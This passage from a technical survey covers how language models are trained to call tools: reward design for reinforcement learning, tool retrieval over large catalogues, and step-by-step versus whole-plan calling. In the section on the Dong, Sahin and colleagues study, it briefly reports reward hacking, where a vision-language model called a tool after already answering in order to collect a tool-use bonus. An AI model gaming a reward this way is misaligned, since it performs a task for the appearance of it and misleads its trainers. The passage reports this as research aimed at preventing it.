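The limit of one call per input was meant to stop the model from calling tools endlessly without answering. Removing it would not have been enough to make Toolformer chain calls, using one tool's output as another's input. For example, a question about which team a footballer plays for now would be best answered by getting the date from the calendar and including it in a question to the next tool. Toolformer's training text contained no such chains because GPT-J wrote the calls for each tool separately.

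Toolformer did not learn to refine its searches, for a similar reason. Each search in the training text appears once, with its result, and the passage then continues, so the text contains no examples of a poor result followed by a better query.

Schick and colleagues also report that small changes in the input's wording could determine whether the model made a call, and that the method ignores how much computation a call takes. Under the same threshold, it could keep a slow search that lowers the loss by 1.1 and discard an instant calculation that lowers it by 0.9.

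The filter imposes a deeper restriction because it favors results that match the next words on a web page. If the page is wrong, the filter may treat a correct result as unhelpful. Many calls also have no next words to check against. A user may want a flight booked, for example, but no web page text would show whether the booking was right.

### Keeping attempts that end in the right answer

One alternative is to judge a call by the final answer. TALM did this in 2022 for one task at a time. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) tried it with Llama 3, which already follows instructions, and replaced the in-context examples with a short description of each tool.

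They had the 8-billion-parameter version answer general-knowledge and math questions with access to a calculator, Wikipedia search and a translator, then fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the known answer. In another version, they paired a correct attempt made with tools with a wrong attempt at the same question made without them, and trained the model to prefer the correct one. These pairs serve a similar purpose to L⁻ − L⁺ because they identify questions where tools helped.

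In one question, the model must find the total cost of a doctor's visit: $200 for a cast, half an hour at $300 an hour, 30 pills at $4 each and two hours of parking at $6 an hour. Without the calculator, the model counted the half hour as $45 and answered $477. With the calculator, it wrote the whole sum as one expression and got the correct answer, $482.

The overall results were less convincing. Training improved performance by 3.7% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, and had mixed effects on three other tests. Before training, giving the model tools had lowered its accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% on math problems and from 77.9% to 75.8% on general knowledge. Luo and colleagues conclude that tools help mainly when the model lacks the knowledge it needs, and that a badly chosen call can lead it to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise have got right. A correct answer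 is also weak evidence of a good call, because the model may have already known the answer.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the failed attempts as well. The model tries the same task several times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The systems described here all use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each attempt with the others in its group:

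Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is the advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt.

The reward can depend on the calls, the final answer or both. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) rewarded calls for resembling a reference call. An attempt earns points for the right tool, argument names and values, and the software converts the total to a scale from −3 to 3. The right format earns one more point.

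Qian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on 4,000 examples and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference calls. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a broad test of tool calling, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.97% before training, 36.53% after fine-tuning and 58.38% after reinforcement learning. They attribute the drop after fine-tuning to memorising the examples. But fine-tuning clearly helped the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and for a small Llama model it did about as well on BFCL as reinforcement learning.

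Reinforcement learning also made some of the models better at refraining from calling tools that do not fit the request, which one part of BFCL tests. Scores on that part rose from 56.01% to 84.85% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 62.66% to 76.68% for the 7-billion one. But the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 82.49% to 56.44%, and the Llama model also did slightly worse. In one example, a user asks to buy a cinema ticket in San Jose for 11 at night but does not name a film. The trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model asks for the title and the date instead of making them up. Toolformer's training text had no examples of this because it consisted of web pages, not requests.

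### MATCH: from the reward to the results

ToolRL's points have a flaw, which Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, set out to fix. A call to the wrong tool can still earn points for its arguments. They made each part of the reward depend on the one before:

- 0.4 for the right tool
- another 0.3 if the argument names are also all correct
- another 0.3 if the values are all correct as well

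The weather lookup from the beginning shows the difference. The reference call is `weather(region="NYC")`, and the four attempts below are made up. The scores follow the two published formulas, without the points for format.

| Attempt | ToolRL reward | MATCH reward | Advantage with MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weather(region="NYC")` | 3 | 1.0 | 1.28 |
| `weather(region="Boston")` | 1 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
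| `weather(city="NYC")` | −1 | 0.4 | −0.34 |
| `news(region="NYC")` | 1 | 0 | −1.42 |

ToolRL's formula scores a call to the news tool about New York the same as a call for the weather in Boston, and higher than a call to the right tool with a misnamed argument. MATCH ranks the news call last, and training pushes the model away from it most strongly.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. This is a problem on hard tasks. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) points out that a group of equally bad calls gives the model no direction for improvement. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports the same difficulty with math problems on which none of 16 attempts succeeded.

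MATCH chooses training examples by difficulty. Before training, the model attempts each example many times, and its failure rate becomes the example's difficulty. In each round, MATCH selects the examples close to the average difficulty and the hardest 30% of those further above it. It updates the difficulties from the rewards as the model improves.

Liu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as ToolRL on the same 4,000 examples. API-Bank tests calls to 73 tools in conversations, and BFCL's multi-turn part requires calls over several exchanges.

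| Training | API-Bank | BFCL, overall | BFCL, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.48% | 41.97% | 4.25% |
| Fine-tuning on the 4,000 reference calls | 47.07% | 36.53% | 0.75% |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | 60.47% | 53.91% | 10.00% |
| ToolRL, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 64.32% | 57.73% | 11.25% |
| MATCH | 72.19% | 62.87% | 22.63% |

On API-Bank, the new reward alone improved on ToolRL by 2.4 points and the choice of examples alone by 1.0, but together they improved on it by 7.9. The exact weights matter less. When the reward was divided among tool, names and values in six other ways, the score stayed between 69.32% and 72.50%.

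The size of the API-Bank gain is less certain. Most of it comes from the hardest of the test's three levels, where the score rose from 35.11% to 62.60%. The score at that level is very sensitive to training details. It dropped to 45.80% when Liu and colleagues gave every example the same starting difficulty instead of measuring it. With Qwen models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, MATCH beat ToolRL's published API-Bank results by only about one point.

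This training fixes several of Toolformer's limitations. The prompt describes whichever tools are available, so the model is not limited to a fixed set of five. A quarter of the training examples have disguised function names, so the model has to rely on the descriptions. Examples can need several calls, and those from longer conversations include the earlier exchanges, so the model can learn to act on previous results.

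MATCH's main drawback is that it requires a correct reference call for every training example, whereas Toolformer needed only plain web text and a few hand-written examples per tool. The reward only compares the model's call with the reference call, so no tool has to run during training, but a different call that would have worked just as well gets a low reward. *SpaceTools* (2025) used a similar reward for a comparison model and had to get the reference calls from Claude. MATCH also doesn't penalize extra calls, and measuring the difficulties before training took 128 attempts per example, or about half a million in total. After training, the model still failed more than three quarters of the multi-turn tasks.

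A model can generate its own reference calls for training. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model together. One copy makes up a request, a list of tools and the correct call, and the other tries to produce that call. The first copy gets the highest reward for tasks that the second gets right between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

When the second copy had 1.5 billion parameters, its average on five tests rose from 24.85% to 47.84%. The same model reached 46.06% after training on ToolRL's 4,000 curated examples, so the invented tasks were at least as useful. But small models stopped improving after about three rounds, and a 3-billion-parameter model gained only 4.5 points in that time.

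### Rewarding the answer

A reward based on the answer requires no reference calls and leaves the model free to find its own sequence of calls. In *Tool-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a model write Python in up to ten steps, with the output of each step available to the next. A small language model scores the final answer 1 if it is correct and 0.5 if it is partly correct. The software adds up to 0.3 for valid Python and up to 0.3 for code that runs without errors. If the code works, a wrong answer can still score 0.6, compared with 1.6 for a correct one.

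This training taught the model to chain tool calls and refine its searches, which Toolformer could not do. In one example, the question was when a label was added to an old issue on the software site GitHub. The untrained model searched once, found no date and guessed. The trained model searched, tried the site directly without success, then reworded its search and found a date.

On GAIA, a set of practical tasks that involve web searches and files, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.30% to 19.39% after training on 1,300 questions with answers. Plain GRPO had lowered it to 9.09%. Most of the improvement came from using only questions that the model answered correctly in 20% to 80% of its trial attempts, which again avoids groups of equal rewards. Training took 41.5 hours because running real tools was slow. Zhang and colleagues cut this to 22.3 hours by reusing half of the attempts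 from earlier steps.

Rewarding a model for its answers gives it little guidance on how to use a tool, and answering without the tool may be easier. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to zoom in on pictures, rotate them and draw on them. They tested several rewards on questions about scanned documents, many of which were rotated or flipped.

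| Reward | Score on the documents |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 |
| Correct answers only | 62.6 |
| Correct answers, plus a bonus for using tools | 71.1 |
| Correct answers and correct tool use at the same time | 58.1 |
| Correct tool use first, correct answers afterwards | 77.3 |

The bonus led to reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The model often gave its answer first and called the tool afterwards. Training in two stages avoided this by teaching the model to use the tools before its answers counted towards the reward. This method requires knowing the correct use of each tool, but that can be easy to work out. For example, the software had rotated the pages itself, so the rotation needed to correct them was already known. The training took a lot of computing power, with 32 of Nvidia's H200 processors, and on several other tests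 the two stages did no better than rewarding answers alone.

Toolformer checks whether a call's result makes the next five tokens easier to predict, and *ToolVision* (2026) makes a similar comparison on whole answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question with and without tools. During reinforcement learning, successful tool use earns extra reward only on questions where the tools had helped.

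## Choosing among many tools

To use tools, a model must decide whether to call one, which one to call, and which arguments to give it. If a user asks how hot it will get in New York today, the model can go wrong by making up a forecast, calling a news tool, or looking up the weather in Boston. Choosing among a few tools with distinct uses is easy, but it gets much harder when there are hundreds and their uses overlap.

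VisProg, ViperGPT and Toolformer avoid the problem by limiting the choice of tools. In VisProg, GPT-3 chooses from the modules in its worked examples, so whoever writes the examples decides which modules are available. ViperGPT's prompt lists the functions, and Surís and colleagues adapted the list to each benchmark. Toolformer needs no list because the model generates the tool's name as the next text after opening a call, and fine-tuning has made the names of five tools probable in suitable places.

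In all three systems, people also decided in advance which software does the work behind each tool. HuggingGPT leaves that to ChatGPT.

### How HuggingGPT picks a model

Hugging Face has more models for a type of subtask, such as object detection, than a prompt can describe, so HuggingGPT narrows them down in four steps:

1. The software keeps only the models whose type matches the subtask.
2. It ranks them by how often people have downloaded them.
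3. It puts the top K models into a prompt, each with its name, some metadata and its description, together with the user's request and the planned subtask.
4. ChatGPT picks one model and gives a reason.

For the muffin question, the answer to this prompt might look like this (a constructed example, though the detector is one that HuggingGPT used in a demonstration):

```
{"id": "facebook/detr-resnet-101",
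 "reason": "It detects common objects, so it can find the muffins and children."}
```

The format puts the model's name before the reason. ChatGPT generates text from left to right, so it has already chosen the model before it writes the reason, which may be only a justification after the fact.

With this design, developers can add a new model by supplying only a description, without rewriting the prompt or retraining ChatGPT. However, the model must have enough downloads to reach the top K before ChatGPT can choose it.

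Shen and colleagues defend the ranking in a footnote, saying that downloads reflect popularity and quality "to some extent". That is reasonable, since a model that many people use probably works, but the ranking doesn't depend on the request. Every object-detection subtask gets the same K candidates, whether the picture shows muffins or a chest X-ray. A detector trained on baked goods might be the best one for the muffins, but few people need one, so ChatGPT would probably never receive its description. A new model has the same problem, because it starts with no downloads however good it is.

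HuggingGPT's human evaluation doesn't show how much this matters, because it scores the model shortlist together with ChatGPT's choice from it.

### When the list gets long

The simplest alternative to a shortlist is to describe every tool in the prompt. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of lengthening this list. They work with Alibaba Cloud, whose services offer more than 20,000 operations an agent could call, such as creating a server or a network.

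The first limit on the number of tools is the size of the model's context window. Each tool description took the Qwen models about 1,400 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash, which accepts a million tokens, had room for 774 tools, and Claude Opus 4.5, which accepts 200,000, had room for 125. A single Alibaba security service has 921 operations, more than either model could fit. Long lists also slow models down. Qwen3-Max took more than 200 seconds to produce a call when given 180 tools.

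Accuracy falls well before the list of tools fills the available space. On ToolBench, a public collection of tools and requests, the model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. Accuracy falls partly because the model gets worse at deciding whether to call a tool at all. In another test, the share of requests for which it called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew.

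### Searching by keyword and by meaning

A retriever is software that searches the catalogue and gives the controller a shortlist. Unlike HuggingGPT's download ranking, it normally uses the request.

A keyword retriever scores each tool by the words its name and description share with the request. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight. This works well for exact names but badly when the user and the tool's developer use different words. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) mentions requests about time dilation for which the right tool had a name like "reflect_notes". On the benchmark containing those requests, BM25 ranked the right tool first for only 33% of requests.

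An embedding retriever matches requests to tools by meaning. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever embeds all the tool descriptions in advance, embeds the request when it arrives, and returns the tools with the closest embeddings. On the same benchmark, one such retriever ranked the right tool first for 60% of requests. However, it can fail to distinguish exact identifiers, so two products with similar descriptions may get nearly identical embeddings.

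Li and colleagues run both searches and merge the results:

score(tool) = 1 / (c + rank by keyword) + 1 / (c + rank by embedding)

Here c is a constant that reduces the advantage of the top ranks. If c is 60, for example, a tool that comes third in both searches scores 0.032, while a tool that comes first in one and is missing from the other scores 0.016. The hybrid therefore favours tools that do fairly well in both.

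They tested the retrievers on 3,616 of Alibaba's tools. Each one returned 15, and a Qwen model chose from those.

| Retriever | Right tool among the 15 | Model picks the right tool |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 67.7% | n/a |
| Embedding, fine-tuned on ToolBench | 78.6% | 70.6% |
| Embedding, no fine-tuning | 83.1% | 72.1% |
| Hybrid | 98.2% | 81.6% |

The fine-tuned retriever was almost perfect on ToolBench, but it did worse on Alibaba's tools than an embedding retriever without that training. A company whose tool catalogue keeps changing would have to keep retraining the fine-tuned retriever.

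The hybrid's 81.6% comes from Alibaba's catalogue and the full list's 78.2% from ToolBench, so the two figures are not comparable. On ToolBench, every retriever that Li and colleagues tried beat the full list of 640 tools. On Alibaba's catalogue, the full list of 752 tools did not fit into the prompt, so there is no full-list result to compare with the hybrid's.

Shortening the list from 372 tools to 15 cut the average time to choose a tool from 55.7 seconds to 6.2 seconds, and the number of tokens used from about 506,000 to 21,000.

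Search works only if the request contains something to search for. Some of Alibaba's users type only a server's identifier. In a set of real requests that included many like this, the right tool was among the top 15 results only 80.8% of the time. When Li and colleagues had a language model first rewrite the requests, using rules that link each identifier pattern to a type of object, the figure rose to 99.7%.

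A request may also name only the last step of a job. To create a load balancer, an agent typically has to create a network and a switch first, but a search for "load balancer" may not find the tools for either. With 3,616 tools, the retriever returned every prerequisite for only 24.5% of such requests. When the agent could search again for missing tools, it found them all 56.1% of the time, but it never completed a chain of five or more. Li and colleagues worked out in advance which tools produce the inputs that others need, then added those tools to the shortlist. This found every prerequisite, but a perfect score is not surprising because the reference chains seem to come from the same links between inputs and outputs.

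A retriever normally returns its closest matches even if none of them fits. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, therefore set a minimum similarity. If no tool in their library reaches it, a language model writes a new one, and the software tests it before adding it. When the library grows beyond its limit, the software deletes tools it has rarely used.

### Searching by the steps taken so far

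In a task with many steps, the calls already made often indicate the next tool better than the user's words do. For example, someone who asks a shop to change a delivery address does not mention that the agent must look up the customer first. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) presents a retriever that uses records of successful past tasks.

TRACER stores the recorded sequences of calls as a tree. Suppose that ten past tasks began by finding the customer and opening the order, after which six cancelled the order and four changed the address. An agent that has just made the same two calls is at the point where the tree splits, and the candidates for its next call are the cancelling tool and the address tool. TRACER scores each candidate t as follows, apart from a scaling factor that does not affect the ranking:

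score(t) = (1 − w) · L(t) + w · P(t)

P(t) is the logarithm of the fraction of past tasks that took that branch (0.6 or 0.4 in this example). L(t) is higher the more closely the current conversation resembles those in which the agent took that branch. If the customer has just mentioned moving house, L(t) is higher for the address tool, even though cancelling was more common. TRACER learns how to set the weight w at each step. On the main benchmark, w averaged only 0.019, so the resemblance between conversations counted far more than the frequencies.

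If the agent's calls match nothing in the tree, or the scores are too similar, TRACER falls back on comparing the conversation with the tool descriptions.

Kher and colleagues tested TRACER one step at a time. They recorded the model's choice, then continued with the correct call so that a mistake could not affect later steps. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose the right tool.

| Tools in the prompt | Retail and telecom (128 tools) | Banking (103 tools) |
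|---|---|---|
| All of them | 57.2% | 55.0% |
| Five chosen by TRACER | 61.9% | 45.7% |
| Five chosen by TRACER, plus three general-purpose tools | 59.9% | 51.6% |
| Five chosen by embedding the descriptions | 27.7% | 9.5% |

On the retail and telecom tasks, TRACER improved accuracy by 4.7 points and shortened the prompt by 80%. In one case, a customer asked for a prepaid return label. With every tool available, the model tried to start the return, which it could not have undone. TRACER ranked the tool for starting returns ninth, so the model, given only the top five tools, fetched the label instead.

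In banking, all four language models tested did better when shown every tool than with TRACER. Half of the calls there go to two tools that search documents or match text. An agent may need these at almost any point, so previous calls are little help in predicting when. The conversations are also varied enough that 43.4% of the steps matched nothing in the tree, compared with 12.7% for retail and telecom. For those steps, TRACER had to rely on the tool descriptions, which were of little use in banking. Adding three general-purpose tools to every shortlist recovered much of the loss, and with two of the four models this version beat the full list.

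Kher and colleagues report that TRACER beat the full list in 21 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but that count uses the better of the two versions for each combination. The plain version with five tools beat the full list in 19.

The gains mostly disappeared when GPT-5.4 carried out complete retail and telecom tasks, where its earlier mistakes affected later steps. It succeeded 58.3% of the time with 30 tools from TRACER and 58.2% with all 128. With shorter lists it usually did slightly worse than with the full one, because a single wrong call can take the agent to a point that the tree does not contain. The prompts were still 61% shorter, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini gained about 15 points. TRACER also needs records of successes, so it cannot help with a new catalogue.

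The poor results for embeddings differ from Alibaba's, where an embedding retriever found the right tool 83.1% of the time. This is probably because the cloud requests mostly describe the operation the user wants, while a conversation with a bank customer rarely describes the agent's next step. The Alibaba retriever also returned 15 tools instead of five.

### Tools as tokens

Another approach skips the search and trains the model to produce the name of the right tool, as Toolformer does. Ordinary words are enough to name Toolformer's five tools. ToolGen extended the idea to the almost 47,000 tools in ToolBench by giving each one a new token. The model then chooses a tool the same way it chooses the next word.

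*ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out two problems with giving each tool its own token. The new tokens add more than a third to the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B, the model used in the paper. The tokens are also unrelated to one another, so what the model learns about one weather tool does not help it with another.

ToolWeaver gives each tool a short sequence of codes instead. Two sets of 256 codes, for example, would add 512 tokens to the vocabulary but allow 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations. To assign the codes, the software finds the code in the first set closest to the tool's embedding, subtracts it, and matches the remainder to a code in the next set. Tools with similar descriptions therefore tend to share their first code. Training also encourages similar codes for tools that agents often use for the same request. A weather tool might be 1-1 and an air-quality tool 1-2,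 which helps with a question such as whether it is a good day to take a child to the park.

Fang and colleagues then fine-tune the model, first to produce the right codes for a request and then to carry out whole tasks. While the model writes a code, the software blocks any token that would not lead to an existing tool.

The hardest tasks in ToolBench need several tools from different categories. On these, ToolWeaver's top choice was right 88% of the time, compared with 81% for ToolGen, 18% for an embedding retriever and 10% for BM25. ToolWeaver completed 52.2% of these tasks, while ToolGen completed 36.3%. On tasks that need several tools from one category, though, ToolWeaver did slightly worse than ToolGen.

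ToolGen and ToolWeaver damage the model's ordinary language. Toolformer's training barely changed GPT-J's perplexity, its uncertainty about the next token, but Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.3 to 104.5 with ToolGen and to 25.4 with ToolWeaver. ToolWeaver's summaries of news articles were still almost as good as before. Changing the catalogue is also harder. A retriever can find a new tool as soon as the tool has a description, whereas ToolWeaver has to assign it a code that the model has learned to use.

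### How many tools to show

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but it also makes the right tool harder to pick out. Li and colleagues write this as a product:

overall accuracy = (chance that the right tool is on the list) × (chance that the model picks it if it is)

The experiment varied the length of the shortlist for the 3,616 Alibaba tools. In the figures below, the overall figure for 50 tools is the product of the other two.

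| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Model picks it if listed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 75.7% |
| 15 | 98.2% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy was highest with a list of 15 tools. It fell by 1.4 points with 50 tools and by 5.7 points with only five, so if the best length is unknown, a list that is somewhat too long is safer than one that is too short, at least for accuracy.

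People often judge a retriever by how often the right tool is on its list, and that number can be misleading. A retriever that returns the whole catalogue always scores 100%. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this by comparing the retriever with a random draw:

bits over random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is how often the retriever's list contains a suitable tool, and P_rand is how often a random list of the same length would. Each additional bit is a doubling of the retriever's success rate relative to chance. If only one tool in a catalogue of N is right and the list has K tools, P_rand is K/N.

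By this measure, the Alibaba hybrid did very well. A random list of 15 tools from 3,616 would contain the right one 0.4% of the time, so the hybrid's 98.2% success rate scores about 7.9 bits. If the 15 were chosen from only 20 tools, the same rate would score only 0.4 bits, because a random list would succeed 75% of the time.

A random choice is even more likely to be right when several tools suit the task. Repantis and colleagues take an example from Anthropic's developer guidance, in which the descriptions of 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens, and suppose that four of those tools suit the task.

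| Tools shown | Chance that a random list has a suitable tool | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

They conclude that developers should filter tools aggressively. But the calculation measures the retriever, not the model that uses its list. Showing all the tools in the banking benchmark would score 0 bits, yet it gave better results than showing TRACER's five. Showing the 15 ToolBench tools would also score 0 bits, yet the Qwen model chose correctly from them 92.4% of the time. A score near zero means the retriever has contributed almost nothing, which is a problem only if the full list is too long for the model or too expensive.

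In their later paper, Repantis and colleagues used the measure to vary the length of the list from one request to the next. A small program goes down the retriever's ranking one tool at a time, either stopping or continuing after each. In training, its reward is zero if the right tool is not on the list when it stops. Otherwise the reward is −log₂(P_rand), which is larger for a shorter list. The program therefore learns to stop early when the top match looks convincing and to continue otherwise.

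They tested the lists with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 requests and a catalogue of 370 functions, using BM25 for the ranking.

| List | Right tool on the list | Claude picks it if listed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Variable, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues emphasise the rise from 87.1% to 93.1%, but those figures exclude requests for which the right tool was missing from the list. Overall, always showing five tools did slightly better, by about two requests out of 120. The gap was wider for the 23 requests where BM25 ranked the right tool between second and fifth. Claude picked the right tool for 60.9% of these requests when it was shown five tools. The variable list included the right tool only 62.3% of the time, and Claude picked it in 76.8% of those cases, so its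 accuracy across the 23 requests was about 48%.

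## Code or JSON, and planning all at once or step by step

After choosing a tool, a model has to write the call. Developers choose the form of the calls, which can be a restricted program, full Python, JSON or plain text. They also choose whether the model writes the whole plan before any tool runs or writes one call at a time, receiving each result before writing the next call.

VisProg, ViperGPT and HuggingGPT write plans in three different forms, but in each the controller writes the whole plan first. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model write one call at a time as text. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeAct, which also works one step at a time but writes each step in Python. Most current agents make JSON calls one step at a time.

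| Form | Whole plan first | Step by step, with results in view |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted program | VisProg | n/a |
| Full Python | ViperGPT | CodeAct, PyVision |
| JSON | HuggingGPT | Most current agents |
| Text | n/a | ReAct, Toolformer (one call per input in its tests) |

### An empty result and a loop

Suppose that the detector returns an empty list for "muffin" because its own label for them is "cupcake". The VisProg program for the muffin question would count zero muffins, calculate `0 // 2` and return 0. A model that works step by step could recover:

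1. It calls the detector with "muffin" and receives an empty list.
2. It calls the detector with "cupcake" and receives eight boxes.
3. It calls the detector with "child", receives two boxes and divides eight by two.

A Python program can also deal with an empty result, but only if the model wrote a branch for it in advance:

```
muffins = image_patch.find("muffin")
if not muffins:
    muffins = image_patch.find("cupcake")
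```

This still fails if the detector's label is "bread".

Suppose the user asks how many of the muffins contain chocolate. The system has to check each muffin separately. A Python `for` loop can do this, as in the helmet example, but HuggingGPT's JSON plan cannot contain a loop. A model that makes JSON calls step by step can also do it, but it has to write one call per muffin once it has their boxes, so 80 muffins would require 80 calls.

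Either Python or step-by-step timing therefore solves the loop. Only step-by-step timing helps with a result that the model did not anticipate.

### ReAct

In ReAct, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a Wikipedia tool with commands to search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. The in-context examples repeated a sequence of thought, action (a call) and observation (the call's result). The thought is text in which the model can draw a conclusion or change its plan, such as by deciding to search for something else. ReAct extends the model's choices at each step from A, the set of possible calls, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. A thought from L runs no tool and only adds to the model's context.

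They tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts only, no tool | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Calls only, no thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Thoughts only, majority vote of 21 attempts | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, with the majority vote as a fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |

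Thoughts improved the calls on both tests, but on HotpotQA ReAct did slightly worse than the same model without a tool. Yao and colleagues examined 50 of ReAct's wrong answers. In 23% of them, a search had returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering. Another 47% were reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thought and action. A model that receives an empty result can change its plan, but PaLM often failed to do so.

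None of these baselines writes a complete plan in advance, so the results provide little evidence about when to plan. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) also attributes ReAct's success on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, to in-context examples that closely resemble the test tasks, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions. It reports that trivial changes, such as using synonyms, could hurt ReAct's performance.

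### m&m's: whole plans against single steps

Ma and colleagues directly compared planning all at once with planning step by step. Their benchmark, m&m's, has 33 working tools: 13 machine learning models, 11 image-processing modules taken from VisProg, and nine public services such as weather forecasts and Wikipedia search. One request is to identify a piece of clothing in a picture and explain its cultural relevance, which takes an image classifier followed by a Wikipedia search.

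For each task, Ma and colleagues sampled a sequence of compatible tools and paired it with a real picture, text or recording. GPT-4 wrote a matching request, and ordinary software wrote the correct plan. Three annotators checked 4,427 pairs of requests and plans and unanimously approved 1,565. Removing plans that gave poor results and some that used the most common tools left 882 test tasks. Of these, 70 need one tool, 159 need two and 653 need three.

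They tested ten models. The table shows how often five of them chose the right tools in the right order when writing JSON. In the columns marked "no results", the model only found out whether the software could read its JSON. In the others, it also received the tools' outputs or error messages.

| Model | Step by step, no results | Step by step, with results | Whole plan, no results | Whole plan, with results |
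|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.68% | 51.93% | 70.63% | 71.43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.27% | 18.59% | 59.64% | 57.48% |
| Gemini Pro | 24.83% | 30.27% | 41.84% | 40.70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.41% | 14.06% | 45.80% | 45.12% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.25% | 3.74% | 11.90% | 10.88% |

Planning all at once scored higher than planning step by step in every row. Without tool results, the gap was nine points for GPT-4 and 40 for GPT-3.5, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that the choice matters less for stronger models. But with tool results, GPT-4's gap grew to almost 20 points because its step-by-step score fell.

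The main cause was that models tended to end the task after a message that a step had succeeded, even if the request needed more steps. GPT-4 did better planning step by step than all at once when a request needed only one tool (84.29% against 78.57%), but worse when a request needed three (57.12% against 67.38%).

Step-by-step planning also has little chance to help on this benchmark. Every task has a fixed sequence of tools that the model can work out from the request, so no result should change the plan. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they left out tasks whose later steps depend on earlier results. They found that these models planned short, predictable tasks better in one go, but that finding does not extend to the cupcake problem.

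Working step by step also used more input tokens. GPT-4 processed about 8,900 per task instead of 2,200, because it took 3.5 turns instead of one and each new call repeats the tool list and the earlier steps.

### Three kinds of feedback

Ma and colleagues gave the models three kinds of feedback, which also apply to whole plans because a model can revise its plan and submit it again:

- Parsing feedback reports that the software could not read the JSON or the code.
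- Verification feedback comes from fixed rules. It reports a tool that does not exist, a wrong argument name, or a tool that cannot accept the previous tool's output.
- Execution feedback runs the tools and returns their outputs or error messages.

The table shows the share of whole JSON plans that ran without an error.

| Model | Parsing only | Parsing and verification | Parsing and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
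| Llama 2 13B | 38.10% | 68.03% | 71.09% |
| Llama 2 70B | 31.52% | 71.32% | 54.65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.46% | 96.15% | 96.72% |
| GPT-4 | 97.73% | 98.86% | 96.48% |

Weak models improved a lot, but GPT-4 had almost no room to improve. Verification was often more useful than execution for correcting argument names, because its rules identify the exact mistake, while a running tool's error message can be vague.

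However, a plan can run and still be wrong. Feedback slightly lowered most models' scores for choosing the right tools, by up to five points. Models sometimes replaced a correct tool when the feedback was only about a different error. Neither verification nor execution shows a model that it has picked an unsuitable tool.

Ma and colleagues recommend that models plan all the steps at once, write the plan in JSON, and receive feedback. People judged the final outputs for 85 of the requests, and for GPT-4 their judgments support only part of this advice.

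| GPT-4's plan | Feedback | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in JSON | Parsing | 70.00% |
| Whole plan in JSON | All three kinds | 64.12% |
| Whole plan in Python | Parsing | 61.18% |
| Step by step in JSON | Parsing | 49.41% |

Planning everything at once in JSON worked best, and more feedback did not improve it. In an automatic check of 210 requests, feedback also had hardly any effect on GPT-4, which scored between 59.07% and 61.73%. The advice about feedback applies mainly to weaker models.

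### When results can change the plan

Timing matters more when the model cannot know at the start what it will find. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in three simulated environments. In one of them, ScienceWorld, a model may have to put a cup in an oven without knowing that the oven door is closed. The models either chose one action at a time or wrote batches of up to five. The costs below are token counts weighted by price, relative to choosing one action at a time.

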